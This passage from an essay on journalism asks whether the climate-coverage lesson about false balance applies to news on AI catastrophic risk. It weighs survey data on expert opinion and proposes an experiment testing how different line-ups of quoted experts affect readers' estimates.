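No equivalent experiment on AI risk seems to exist. The nearest is *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of immediate harm, or as beneficial. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts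 people from other concerns, at least within a single survey. But Hoes and Gilardi measured people's worry, which doesn't show how much the participants thought experts agreed.

### Does the climate lesson apply to AI?

There is a good case that quoting one expert on each side can also distort readers' view of expert opinion on AI. Koehler's participants were judging economists, so the effect isn't limited to climate change. Readers of an AI story usually have less information than his participants did, because they see the quotations without a count of how many experts hold each view. Some narrower questions about AI also have, or have had, a near-consensus among experts. In 2025, the International AI Safety Report found "broad consensus" that the systems of the time couldn't cause a loss of control. A story that year quoting one expert on each side of that question would have misrepresented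 expert opinion, as similar stories about climate change had.

The argument against applying the lesson of climate coverage to AI is that false balance requires lopsided opinion, and measurements of opinion on catastrophic risk from AI show a wide spread. The spread is much more like economists' divided views on the minimum wage than their broad agreement on the carbon tax. AI reporters also have nothing comparable to the decades of measurements that climate reporters could use to check their balance. Applying the climate lesson too eagerly could lead editors to drop one side of a real disagreement.

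Whether quoting one expert per side is fair depends on the exact claim in the story, as it did with the motion at the Munk Debate. Quoting one expert for a claim and one against suggests to many readers that about half of experts accept it. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 58% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance and 38% gave it at least 10%, so one expert per side is a tolerable summary for either threshold. Only about one in ten gave it 25% or more, so equal numbers at that threshold would make the concerned view look about five times as common as it was. A story pairing Yampolskiy's 99.99% with a flat denial of any danger would also misrepresent the field, because neither expert would speak for the many researchers who gave answers such as 2% or 10%. An editor with room for only two experts could reduce the problem by asking each what most of their colleagues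 think.

Most of the September stories carried the opposite risk from the one Boykoff and Boykoff described. Quoting six concerned experts and no skeptic could lead readers to believe that nearly all researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. Koehler's experiments don't show whether readers draw that conclusion, because he never tested a set of experts from only one side. Readers might discount a one-sided set because they know the story is about a warning.

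The experiment suggested for public debates, with different line-ups for randomly chosen groups, would be cheaper to run with news stories. One group could read the Axios explainer as published, another a version without LeCun, and a third a version with three skeptics and three concerned experts. All three groups would then estimate what share of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more. Finding out which version leads to the most accurate estimates would also require a current survey of experts, because the 38% figure is from 2023.
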